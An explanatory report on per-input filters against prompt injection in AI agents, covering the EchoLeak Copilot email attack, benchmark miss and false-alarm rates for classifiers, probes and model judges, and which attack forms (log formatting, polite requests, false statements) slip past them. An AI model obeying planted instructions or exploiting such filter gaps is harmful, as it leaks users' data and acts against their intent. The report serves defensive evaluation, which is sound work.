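# Reliability of per-input filters against prompt injection, and how failures compound across many inputs

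## What does a per-input filter do, and what errors can it make?

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It matters most for agents, which are language models that call tools (a mailbox search, a web browser, a payment system) and act over several steps on a user's behalf. Agents have to read text written by strangers. The model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks whose instructions count. An injection is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads rather than from the user. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, lists indirect prompt injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company.

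A per-input filter is a common defence against prompt injection. It scores each input separately and flags the ones that look like injections. An input is one item, such as an email, a web page or a tool output (anything a tool returns to the agent, such as a search result, a file or a database record).

### The Copilot email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, privately reported to Microsoft that an outsider could extract internal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, its search would retrieve the attacker's email along with internal material, and the model would follow the instructions in the email. Its answer would then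 send sensitive data to a server the attacker controlled. The flaw became known as EchoLeak.

Microsoft ran classifiers meant to keep prompt injections from reaching Copilot's model, but they did not flag the email, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the report by Aim, which discovered the flaw. Aim sells guardrails, so it had an interest in saying this. But the attack could not have worked if the classifiers had stopped the email, and Microsoft accepted the report and repaired the flaw. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), the entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as 9.3, or critical.

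*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May 2025 and the public disclosure to 11 June, and reports that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone using the flaw against customers. So the case is a demonstration by researchers. It shows that a filter in a major product can miss an injection with serious consequences, but not how often that happens.

The email looked like normal business correspondence, which is full of instructions, and this hints at why the filter's job is hard. A colleague's note asking everyone to bring a laptop to a workshop is an instruction too, but a harmless one. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, count a text as an injection when it asks the agent to do something other than what the user requested. Under that definition, the wording of an input does not always determine whether it is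 an injection, because that depends partly on what the user asked for.

### One tool output, step by step

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) uses a running example in which a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The task comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications (banking, office work, Slack, travel) in which researchers test how agents cope with injections.

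The agent calls the password tool, which returns a one-line message confirming the change. Before the message reaches the agent, the filter gives it a score, typically between 0 and 1. The software around the agent compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5 by default, above which the filter flags an input. If the score is below the threshold, the software adds the message to the agent's context (the text the model works from), and the agent moves on to the bill.

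A flag doesn't stop an attack by itself, so someone must decide in advance what happens when a score is above the threshold. Microsoft says of its own classifier that the application must block the flagged text or take some other defensive action. Liu describes a set-up where the application either drops the tool output or halts the task and asks a human. Kale and Vishwanath describe a layered system where a fast filter screens everything and passes only the flagged items to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the whole conversation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the flag in its browser extension to adjust how the agent behaves.

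Asking a person to decide becomes less reliable as the requests add up, because people tire of being asked. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Those prompts were about actions the agent proposed, not suspicious text, but the same would probably happen with a stream of flagged emails.

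PIGuard, one of the filters in Liu's study, gave the password message a score of 1.00. An application that drops flagged outputs would therefore have failed the user's task even though no attacker was involved.

### Three kinds of filter

**Text classifiers.** A fine-tuned text classifier is a fairly small language model trained further, on labelled examples of injected and harmless text, to produce one score per input. The fifteen that Liu tested have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough guide to running costs. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is also a classifier, which the company trains on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. With rare exceptions, such a filter receives only the text of one input, without the user's request or any earlier steps. It may not process all of a long input. The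 classifiers in Liu's study process between 512 and 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Most cut off anything longer, while a few split the input into segments and take the highest score.

**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that takes the agent model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a conversation. The linear probes that Kale and Vishwanath study multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. This adds very little computation, since the agent's model has to compute the activations anyway. These probes use the activations from the last point before the agent replies, when the model has processed the suspicious text but has not acted on it.

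Those activations reflect the entire conversation, including the user's request, so a probe has more information than a text classifier but can also be misled by more of it. Kale and Vishwanath found that probes trained in the standard way reacted partly to how far along the conversation was, regardless of whether there was an injection. Another drawback is that only whoever runs the model can read its activations. Probes are therefore an option for teams that host an open model themselves and for developers such as Anthropic, which runs a prompt-injection probe over the file contents, web pages and command output that its coding agent reads.

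The third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a **judge**. Liu gave two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the model's first word. A judge can thus compare the input with the request, which the definition of an injection seems to require. Its verdict also depends on how the operator words the question. Liu's prompt asked about actions, so it suited injections that only distort the answer poorly. Judges also need more compute and time. Each tool output requires a full pass through a model about a hundred times the size of the smallest classifier in the study, and Kale and Vishwanath put the time for a language-model check at around one second per item. This is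 the reason for the layered arrangement, in which a filter that needs less compute runs first.

Filters are popular mostly because they leave the model and the system's design unchanged. Liu contrasts them with two other kinds of defence, which retrain the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads or redesign the system so that untrusted text never reaches the component that plans the agent's actions. A team can place a text classifier or a judge between the tools and the agent, use it with any model, and replace it easily. Anthropic notes that the inspecting model can be small and fast and need not be the one doing the reasoning, although inspection adds delay.

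A filter cannot guarantee protection. Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which rule out a particular attack by design, from probabilistic ones, which make it less likely, and counts its classifier among the latter. It says that reliably detecting indirect injections by deterministic means is "still an open research challenge". Every filter in use therefore makes errors, and a buyer needs to know which kinds and how many.

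### Counting the errors

A filter can fail by letting an injection through or by flagging a harmless input. Four rates describe how often it makes or avoids these errors.

- The detection rate is the share of injected inputs that the filter flags. Research papers often call it the true-positive rate.
- The miss rate is the share of injected inputs that the filter lets through, or one minus the detection rate.
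- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags. Each such flag is a false alarm.
- Prevalence is the share of all inputs that contain an injection. It describes the traffic and not the filter.

Liu tested PIGuard on AgentDojo's tool outputs. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 73.1% of the injected outputs and 20.0% of the harmless ones. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 inputs, assuming that 100 (1%) contain an injection and 9,900 do not.

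| Threshold | Injections flagged | Injections missed | False alarms | Harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73 | 27 | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| Strict | 2 | 98 | 99 | 9,801 |

The miss rate is a percentage of malicious inputs, while the false-positive rate is a percentage of benign ones, which is easy to forget when the two appear side by side. At the default threshold, the filter misses 27 malicious inputs (27%) and wrongly flags almost two thousand benign ones (20%).

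Other filters did far better than PIGuard in the same test, but they all have the same trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching injections. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so false alarms and detections both fall; lowering it increases both. The number of detections lost for each false alarm avoided depends on how much the scores of harmless and injected inputs overlap. PIGuard gave a routine password confirmation the top score, and if many harmless outputs score that high, a threshold strict enough to let them through will also let through nearly every injection.

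The best threshold depends on what happens after a false alarm. In the system Liu describes, the user's task doesn't get done, and few users would tolerate an agent that loses a fifth of its harmless inputs. In a layered system, a false alarm only adds a second check. Kale and Vishwanath calculated how many second checks a probe trained in the standard way would trigger, assuming that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack and taking medians over six agent models. At the default threshold, the probe caught 100% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and sent 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, or about 88 hours of checking at one second each. A stricter threshold cut this to 20,000 checks, or under six hours, but the probe then caught only 79% of those attacks, so some operators would prefer the default.

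An operator can choose a threshold without any sample attacks by running the filter on ordinary traffic and picking the score that only 1% of inputs exceed. This sets the false-positive rate for similar traffic, but the miss rate remains unknown until someone tests the filter on injections.

### A miss and a successful attack

A missed injection has reached the agent, and that is all. It does harm only if the agent obeys it, and not always then: Microsoft calls an injection successful when the model follows it, but counts it as a vulnerability only where following it has consequences for security, such as leaked data or an action the user never intended. The figure that captures the outcome is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants, after every defence in the test. Where a filter blocks everything it flags and nothing else stands in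 the way, the relation for a single attempt is

attack success rate = miss rate × share of missed injections that the agent obeys.

With a miss rate of 10% and an agent that obeys 8% of what gets through, an attempt succeeds 0.8% of the time.

The second factor must be measured on the missed injections alone. Kale and Vishwanath ran their agents with no filter blocking anything and scored the tool outputs afterwards, so they could also see how each agent responded to attacks that their improved probe would have caught. In applications new to the probe, the agent Qwen3.5-9B fell for 49% of the caught attacks but only 8% of the missed ones. Multiplying the 10% miss rate by 49% would give 4.9%, which is six times too high. Across all six models, the agents fell for 1–21% of the missed attacks and 7–49% of the caught ones, although for Gemma-4-31B both figures were 7%.

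Misses may not always be this mild. A probe reads the activations that produce the agent's reply, so what it catches is plausibly linked to what the agent obeys. A text classifier doesn't use these activations, and the injections it misses could just as well be the ones the agent obeys most readily. In the Copilot case, the classifiers missed the email and the model followed the email's instructions.

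Published figures often give only the product of the two factors. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques, and reported attack success rates for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, with and without safeguards that include classifiers. The rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. Nearly all of the resistance behind the 7.6% figure came from the model, but a reader who saw only that figure could credit the filter.

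## How often do filters miss injections, and do benchmark scores predict it?

Miss rates range from zero to almost 100%, and the same filter can come near either extreme depending on the test. In Liu's study of fifteen text classifiers and two judges, PIGuard missed 5% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of attack instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. At the same false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 98% of the injections in AgentDojo's tool outputs. Teams choose filters by such scores. Mozilla.ai compared nine open filters in 2025 and concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively, which would have been poor advice for a team whose agent reads tool outputs like AgentDojo's.

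### Building a test with known answers

A detection rate means little unless the tester knows which inputs contain an injection. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded each output exactly as an agent would receive it. This produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks, all known to be harmless because Liu planted no attacks.

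Liu planted AgentDojo's own attacks wherever the benchmark lets an outsider write text, repeated the same calls, and compared each output with its clean counterpart. Liu labelled outputs that changed as injected and identical ones as harmless. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output, so the search never found one of the attacks and labelled every output that carried it as harmless. This would have lowered the score of any filter that caught that attack. The corrected main set has 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

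Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu created 584 injected outputs by inserting instructions from InjecAgent, a published collection of attacks on agents, into product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. The two agent benchmarks have different authors, tools, data formats and attacks, so they test a filter fairly independently. BIPIA supplied another 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected inputs.

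### Detection at a low false-positive rate

Default thresholds make filters hard to compare, because one filter may catch more injections than another by flagging more of everything. Liu therefore set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless inputs in a test set, and reported the detection rate at that threshold. This 1% limit is strict because an agent reads far more harmless inputs than injected ones.

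Many papers instead report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen injected input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use. PIGuard's AUROC on AgentDojo is 0.83, yet it catches only 2.1% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Some harmless outputs get high scores, which greatly reduces detection at a strict threshold but has little effect on AUROC.

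Detection at a 1% false-positive rate is also an imprecise measure, because 1% of 585 harmless outputs is only about six, so a few odd cases can change the result a lot. For the judge built on Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for detection on AgentDojo runs from 27% to 75%. Liu also set the thresholds on the same harmless outputs used in the test, which favours the filters somewhat, since an operator has to pick a threshold in advance.

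### Fifteen filters, three benchmarks

The table gives detection rates (%) at a 1% false-positive rate for eight of the fifteen classifiers and both judges. Prompt Guard 2 is Meta's open filter and comes in two sizes. Sheltron, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs were designed for use with agents.

| Filter | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
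| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 31.7 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5 | 73.8 | 90.8 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 14.9 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.3 | 55.3 | 78.3 |

The best filters miss far fewer injections than the typical one. Across all fifteen classifiers, the median miss rate is 77% on AgentDojo, 70% on τ-bench and 90% on BIPIA. Horizon-Labs misses 18% of the injections in AgentDojo, none of the 584 in τ-bench and 62% in BIPIA.

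Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the ranking of filters on one benchmark predicts their ranking on another. It is the share of filter pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, so the better of two filters on BIPIA is also the better one on AgentDojo only about half the time. The correlation is 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

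None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only fifteen filters, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a modest relationship between the agent benchmarks could easily exist. A buyer who relied on it could still end up with a poor filter. Prismor catches 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron goes from 20.1% to 95.2%.

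False-positive rates carry over between benchmarks much better than miss rates. The rates at which filters flag harmless outputs at their default thresholds have a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, and this correlation is statistically significant. A team can therefore learn something general about a filter's false positives from a single agent benchmark, but not about its misses.

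### What the filters had seen in training

PIGuard's developers published its training data, which let Liu look for the cause of its uneven results. The data include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and coding answers), some with attacks inserted. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. The developers followed standard practice and used none of the test half, and Liu's main results use only test-half attacks. But the same people wrote both halves in the same way and inserted them into the same kinds of text, so PIGuard's 95.1% measures how well it performs on inputs similar to its training data.

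Liu separately tested whether having seen an attack in training helps a filter catch it. PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short standalone prompts instead of text inside a tool output. On τ-bench, where those instructions sit in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying an attack it had never seen. Familiarity with the attack gave it no advantage once the surrounding text had changed. This is the best evidence in the study for Liu's explanation that a filter works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. However, the comparison rests on only nine unseen attacks, and the search for attacks in the training data finds exact copies but not paraphrases.

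Horizon-Labs is a contrasting case that also fits the explanation. Its developers also disclosed their sources, and Liu found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks in the five that contain agent-style injections. Those sources share only the form of the input with the agent benchmarks, which is documents and tool responses with instructions planted inside.

However, this explanation does not fit every result in the table. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent-style inputs, but it catches only 20.1% of injections on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet both versions catch more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. The form of a filter's training inputs is therefore a poor predictor of its benchmark score, though still a good reason to distrust that score. Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders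 cannot check what their filters were trained on.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar weakness by training new filters instead of testing released ones. It is a workshop paper from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and its author works at Zenity, a security company. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 public datasets of harmless prompts and various attacks, including jailbreaks and indirect injections. The usual test takes its training and test examples from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with leaving each dataset out of training in turn and testing on it. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the loss was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

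A filter can do well in the usual test by recognising which dataset an example comes from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so recognising one of these is enough to classify the example correctly. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. But dataset recognition may not explain the whole gap, which remained when Fomin looked only at datasets that mix attacks and harmless text. Removing the features most tied to particular datasets hardly changed the scores, and seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

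Individual results vary much more than the averages do. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B still caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both probes would have looked nearly perfect to a developer who tested them in the usual way.

Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, which led both agent benchmarks, missed most of the injections in a later test on legal contracts. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work at the contract-review software company Ivo, tested eleven open filters in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. They planted nine attack instructions in 60 contracts from a public collection and 60 from their own. At a 1% false-positive rate, Horizon-Labs caught 31.5% and 38.0% of the injections in the two collections, and Wolf Defender caught between 2% and 3%. The smaller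 Prompt Guard 2 caught less than 0.5%, compared with about 61% on both agent benchmarks.

Even Horizon-Labs's lead on contracts overstates how well it detects attacks, because it was partly reacting to the contract having been edited. When Heimann and colleagues inserted harmless passages, its score usually rose too. The attacks were also different, since many imitate legal drafting, so the test can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the attacks, but a buyer faces both at once anyway.

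### What probes learn

Kale and Vishwanath found that probes, which use the agent model's activations instead of the text, have shortcuts of their own. They tested probes on six open models, with about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each.

The usual evaluation takes runs in which an attack occurred and measures how well the probe distinguishes the moment just after the agent has read an injection from other moments in the same runs. These moments also differ in other ways, because AgentDojo's injections tend to arrive at predictable points in a conversation and make the tool output longer.

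To measure how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline that uses only seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the count of messages so far, and three give the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. The baseline doesn't use the model or the words. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, while the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. A high score in this evaluation is therefore no evidence that a probe detects injections.

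Kale and Vishwanath made a better comparison by matching each attack with its "clean twin", the same point in a run of the same task without the attack. They also built harmless look-alikes, in which an ordinary notice replaces the attacker's request inside the same formatting. Against clean twins, the seven-number baseline's AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probes kept a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold, the probes flagged a median 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes in applications seen in training.

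To remedy this, Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data as matched negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the attacks in everything except the injection. They added the clean twins, other moments from clean runs, and the look-alikes, as well as attacks stripped of their formatting so that a probe could not classify cases by formatting alone. The table shows the median percentage of cases flagged at the default threshold. The harmless instructions are sentences meant for a human reader, and no probe was trained on any.

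| Case | Seen applications, standard probe | Seen applications, matched negatives | New applications, standard probe | New applications, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attacks without formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The classifier needed both clean twins and look-alikes in its training data, not just more harmless examples. Kale and Vishwanath trained the same classifier on different mixtures. Adding clean twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. But twins did little to reduce false alarms on look-alikes, and the classifier still flagged 89% of them.

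Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 5% of clean twins. In familiar applications, the improved probes then caught between 80% and 98% of attacks, depending on the model. In new applications, they caught between 31% and 96%. Matched negatives raised detection in new applications from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B but lowered it slightly for the two Nemotron models. As with text classifiers, a good result in one setting is weak evidence of how many attacks the filter will miss in another.

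How the operator sets the threshold can matter as much as the training. Kale and Vishwanath also measured how many of the attacks that had fooled the agent each probe caught, using a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs. When the threshold was set on the training applications, the improved probe caught a median of 82% of these attacks in new applications, about the same as the standard probe's 80%. When it was set on the new application's own traffic, the improved probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so it hides much of the weakness that matched negatives fix.

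The effect was even larger for a simple text filter based on word counts. Trained on the same improved data, it caught 87% of the successful attacks in new applications when Kale and Vishwanath set its threshold on local traffic, but only 38% when they kept the old threshold. An operator who keeps a text filter at the developer's threshold could lose more detection than one who chooses the wrong filter.

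These results come only from AgentDojo, which reuses attacker details within an application, such as a single bank account number. A probe may have learned to recognise these details. That could inflate detection in the seen applications, but not in the new ones, which share none of them.

### Commercial filters and real web pages

Liu's study and the probe study are both limited by their use of simulated environments and static attacks, which were written without regard to the filter under test. An attacker who adapts to the filter would lower the detection rates. Liu also didn't test commercial filters, because their models are closed, and there is little independent evidence about them.

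*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is one of the few independent tests. The inputs were cloud logs, the records that software writes as it runs, containing 32 attacks disguised to varying degrees as operational messages. Microsoft's Prompt Shields flagged one attack, the most obvious, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. The guardrail in Amazon's Bedrock service did not inspect tool results. Shah works for Amazon but did the study independently.

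The set is small and Shah wrote every attack by hand, so the result does not give a general miss rate for either product. But a filter that catches none of 32 attacks is unlikely to catch more than about a tenth of attacks like them. Shah also reports that the filters detected these same attacks without the log formatting. This matches Liu's finding with PIGuard that the text around an attack mattered more than the attack itself.

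Vendors' own figures are more favorable but harder to use. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) cites a score of 92.5% for the commercial filter Lakera Guard on a benchmark that Lakera built. The score combines misses and false alarms, so a buyer can't derive a miss rate from it.

A general-purpose model used as a judge may partly avoid the training problem, since nobody has trained it on a particular benchmark's attacks. The training data for Liu's Llama judge end six months before AgentDojo appeared, and it still caught 55% of the injections there. But judges also vary widely. Wu and Maslowski gave three small models the same instructions and a sample of 5,000 attack emails from a public competition. Gemma-3-12B flagged 96% of them and Phi-4-mini flagged 17%. Gemma also wrongly flagged about 42% of a set of harmless prompts chosen for their suspicious-looking words, compared with 1% for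 Phi, so much of the difference comes from how readily each model flags anything.

The wording of the prompt has a similar effect. Fomin tried four prompts on one model, and detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, while the false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt that caught the most injections also flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails.

Newer and larger models detect injections better, but many still raise far too many false alarms to work alone. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses data closer to real traffic than the simulated benchmarks do. The team, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. They kept the exact wording of the injections they found, rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy, and made a clean copy of every page for comparison.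 Of the 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 contain an injection from a live website.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted to act as a detector, wrongly flagged 14.3% of the clean pages in HTML form, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 97% of the injections. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4.0% of the clean pages but caught roughly 80% of the injections. Perplexity's own filter, with 0.8 billion parameters, caught about 98% and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean pages. But Chen and colleagues trained it on pages from the same collection as the test pages, just as PIGuard's developers had done with BIPIA, so it may not outperform the other two on other data.

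All of these detection rates are probably too high for another reason. To find injections among more than a million candidate pages, Chen and colleagues started with pages flagged by an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases. They kept a page only if at least four of six verdicts from three large language models were that it contained an injection. Attacks subtle enough to escape these checks could not enter the benchmark, so missing them could not lower a filter's detection rate.

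## How does performance change with the type of content?

A filter that rarely flags one kind of harmless text may flag most of another. Liu ran the fifteen text classifiers on tool outputs and on about 7,500 harmless passages from business emails, educational web pages and READMEs (the introductory pages of software projects). At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of the web passages and 1.2% of the emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A team that tested it only on office email could therefore have greatly underestimated how many false alarms it would raise once their agent began to query a customer database.

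Other filters flag ordinary prose more often than agent outputs. Prismor flagged 57.7% of the ordinary passages but only 6.5% of AgentDojo's outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of the passages and less than 1% of the outputs on either agent benchmark. Testing a filter on prose can therefore make it look much better or much worse than it will be inside an agent.

### Markup and data formats

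Tool outputs are mostly records, which AgentDojo writes in YAML and τ-bench in JSON. Both formats put a key such as "amount" or "message" before each value. The harmless outputs that the filters flagged contained no instructions, so Liu tested whether the formatting caused the false positives. When Liu removed the YAML keys and gave PIGuard only the values, its false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Its detection rate hardly changed, going from 73.1% to 74.3%.

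READMEs gave a similar result. The ones PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links. Stripping this markup cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6% and ProtectAI v2's from 9.8% to 4.2%.

Cleaning the input is worth doing because it takes almost no work, but it doesn't make a poor filter effective. After Liu removed the keys, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a threshold that allows 1% false positives, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Some harmless outputs evidently still scored higher than most of the injected ones.

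Sheltron accepts a label for the type of input it is scoring. With the generic label, it wrongly flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, compared with 10.6% when Liu used the label for tool results. On τ-bench, switching to the tool-result label cut false positives from 85.6% to 4.4%, so one wrong setting could multiply them nearly twentyfold. However, the correct label also lowered detection on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate, from 30.3% to 20.1%. Liu then tried giving Sheltron the user's request, a use its developers do not document. False positives on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%, and detection on AgentDojo halved. Extra information seems to help a classifier only if it was trained to use that information.

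### The same page in four forms

Liu's comparison between prose and tool outputs changes both the content and the format, whereas Chen and colleagues kept the content fixed. Their benchmark, BrowseSafe++, provides each web page as HTML, Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks), an accessibility tree (the outline of a page that browsers build for screen readers) and a screenshot. The injection appears in all four versions.

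The table gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, both in percent. Half of the test pages contain an injection, so the detection rates can be calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues report. Perplexity trained one filter for the three text forms and another for screenshots. The other rows are general-purpose models prompted to act as detectors.

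| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's filters | 98 / 1 | 94 / 7 | 92 / 6 | 93 / 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 / 14 | 97 / 15 | 96 / 14 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77 / 17 | 61 / 11 | 69 / 12 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97 / 46 | 88 / 33 | 90 / 26 | 83 / 28 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95 / 48 | 72 / 29 | 90 / 39 | 25 / 7 |

GPT-6 Astra performs about the same on every text format, but most of the others do not. Perplexity's text filter misses about 2% of injections in HTML and 6% in Markdown, and its false-positive rate is more than five times as high in Markdown. Many agents convert pages to a simpler format before the model reads them, so a developer who tests the filter on HTML but runs it on the converted text would get both error rates wrong. GPT-5.4 nano catches nearly all injections in HTML but only a quarter in screenshots,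 partly because it flags far less content overall in screenshots, malicious or not.

After conversion to Markdown, detection fell by about 4 percentage points for injections that openly tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. But it fell by 14 to 16 points for several less direct types, such as attempts to change the model's role or the user's stated preferences.

An operator could run a filter on several forms of the same page and act if it flags any of them. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, caught 73.7% of the injections in its best single text form and 87.7% in at least one of three text forms. But a harmless page would also have three chances to trigger a false alarm.

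### What the attacker wants

BIPIA sorts its attacks into five groups by the task in the injected instruction, and filters that do well on one group can fail on another. The table shows the detection rates Liu reports, with each filter's threshold set to flag 1% of BIPIA's harmless inputs.

| Attack group | What the injection asks for | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Task-irrelevant | A harmless task unrelated to the user's | PIGuard 93%, Prompt Guard 1 39%, every other filter and judge at most 20% |
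| Task-relevant | A change to the answer, such as reversing its text | Sheltron 87%, Qwen judge 1% |
| Targeted | A specific aim, such as advertising or a scam | Sheltron 88% |
| Passive code | Code that spies on the user's system | Qwen judge 69% |
| Active code | Code that interferes with the system | Qwen judge 61%, Sheltron 16% |

The most innocent-looking requests are the hardest to catch. An email that asks for a translation, for example, looks the same whether a colleague sent it to a person or an attacker planted it for an agent. It contains no threat, no mention of money or passwords, and often no attempt to override anything. Only the user's request would show that it is an injection, and a text classifier doesn't receive the user's request. A classifier that caught such text would also flag too many ordinary requests to stay within a 1% limit on false positives. PIGuard is the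 exception, probably because its training data included similar requests in BIPIA's own emails and tables.

A judge does receive the user's request, but Liu's judges still missed most of these attacks, perhaps because they were instructed not to flag ordinary requests between people. Liu tried only one prompt. A prompt that asks a broader question might catch more attacks, but how many false alarms it would raise is unknown.

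An agent that performs a harmless task for a stranger usually does little damage. A distorted answer can be more serious, for example if the user relies on an agent's summary of a contract. The agent benchmark results don't measure either risk, because every attack in AgentDojo asks for an action. A filter that catches most of those attacks could still miss most injections that only change what the agent tells the user.

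### Commands and testimony

Detection seems to depend on an attack's wording as well as its aim. Prismor catches most injections on AgentDojo but few in the τ-bench test or BIPIA. Liu suggests that this is because AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands addressed to the model, while the others are less direct. When Liu replaced the three attack templates in the main test with five others from AgentDojo, no filter's detection rate changed by more than about ten points.

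Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They studied attacks on assistants that store information from emails and calendar invitations for later use, and wrote two versions of each of sixteen attacks. One version used firm directives, and the other used false statements or polite requests. GPT-5.4 mini, prompted to look for injections, flagged 85% of the firm versions and 6% of the others. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, flagged none of either. Sixteen attacks are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but a 79-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

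*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from comparing two kinds of text, commands and false safety warnings. The warnings were written as ordinary customer reviews and contained no instruction to the model. The table shows the percentage of each kind that ProtectAI v2 and the commercial filter Lakera Guard flagged.

| Text | ProtectAI v2 | Lakera Guard |
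|---|---|---|
| Commands to the model | 46 | 84 |
| False warnings | 0 | 22 |
| Genuine reviews | 0 | 8 |

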